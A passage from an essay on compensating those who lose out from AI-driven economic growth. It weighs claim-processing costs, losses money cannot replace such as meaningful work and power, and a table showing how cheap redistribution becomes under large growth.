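The case for tolerating uncompensated losses is also strongest when they are small, because compensating them may cost more than it's worth. If it takes £30 of staff time to check each claim for £20, paying the slower commuters uses up £6 million to deliver £4 million. This reason doesn't apply to the reservoir, because its 1,000 losers are easy to find and compensating them would cost each winner about £50. A designer could therefore ignore losses below some low lifetime limit and require actual payment for everything above it. This still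 permits some uncompensated harm, and someone has to choose the limit, but nobody could lose their home without compensation so that other people each gain a few pennies.

Korinek and Stiglitz loosen the rule differently, by comparing groups such as workers and entrepreneurs instead of individuals. They want groups large enough to matter politically or economically, with a safety net for individuals such as an innovator who goes broke because a rival was faster. This may be the best a government can do, but it can hide individual losses inside a group that gains on average, and small groups with no political influence are the least likely to be counted separately.

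### What money can't replace

Compensation of any kind works only if some payment would leave the loser at least as well off as before. That's plausible for Hugo, who can buy other investments. It's less plausible for people who lose something they valued for reasons other than money. Korinek and Stiglitz note that jobs give people meaning as well as wages, and that subsidising jobs may therefore do more good than paying people who don't have them. Beginners also learn from routine work, and if AI takes it over, a cheque for the missing wages won't give them the experience that later employers ask for.

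Power is harder to replace than work. Suppose a ruler enjoys commanding ten million subjects, and an AI gives those subjects a safe way to leave. To compensate him in kind, the AI would have to find ten million other people for him to command. An "almost everyone" clause would let the AI ignore his loss because he is one person in ten million, but it would also let the AI take a blind man's guide dog. Most people would treat the two losses differently because they think the ruler had no right to what he lost, but the clause is based only on how many people lose.

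Great wealth might still make up for many losses of this kind. Suppose a carpenter would accept the end of her trade for ten times her present income. If the economy grows a thousandfold and she gets a proportional share, she receives a hundred times what she asked for. But some desires have a limit. If she stops benefiting from money once her income is a hundred times what it is today, further growth can't compensate her for anything she values more than that. Drexler relies on limited desires to make people willing to share, but those limits also mean that money can compensate for fewer losses.

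His resource argument is strongest for losses that money can repair. In the earlier example, workers earn 60 and innovators earn 40. If AI then reduces wages to nothing, the table shows how much of total income the innovators would have to give up to keep workers at 60 while keeping at least 40 themselves.

| Growth of total income | If every unit arrives | If half of each unit arrives |
|---|---|---|
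| 1.1-fold | 55% | Impossible |
| 1.5-fold | 40% | Impossible |
| 10-fold | 6% | 12% |
| 1000-fold | 0.06% | 0.12% |

At thousandfold growth, compensation would be nearly free even if half the money were lost in transfer. If the baseline is instead a future without AI in which wages grow by 2% a year for twenty years, the cost rises from 60 to about 89, which is still less than a tenth of 1%.

Compensation may go unpaid even when it is cheap. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that very rich innovators may use their influence to resist redistribution, and that once machines are smart enough, innovators may no longer have an interest in paying for other people's education. They also doubt that workers will believe innovators who promise to share once they are rich enough. Compensation may also come too late. A clerk who loses her job in the first year of the expansion needs money that year, when total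 income may have grown by only a tenth (the top row of the table). An AI could borrow against later growth to pay her if lenders believed the growth was coming. Otherwise, a strict filter would forbid the first steps towards the wealth that was supposed to make compensation easy.
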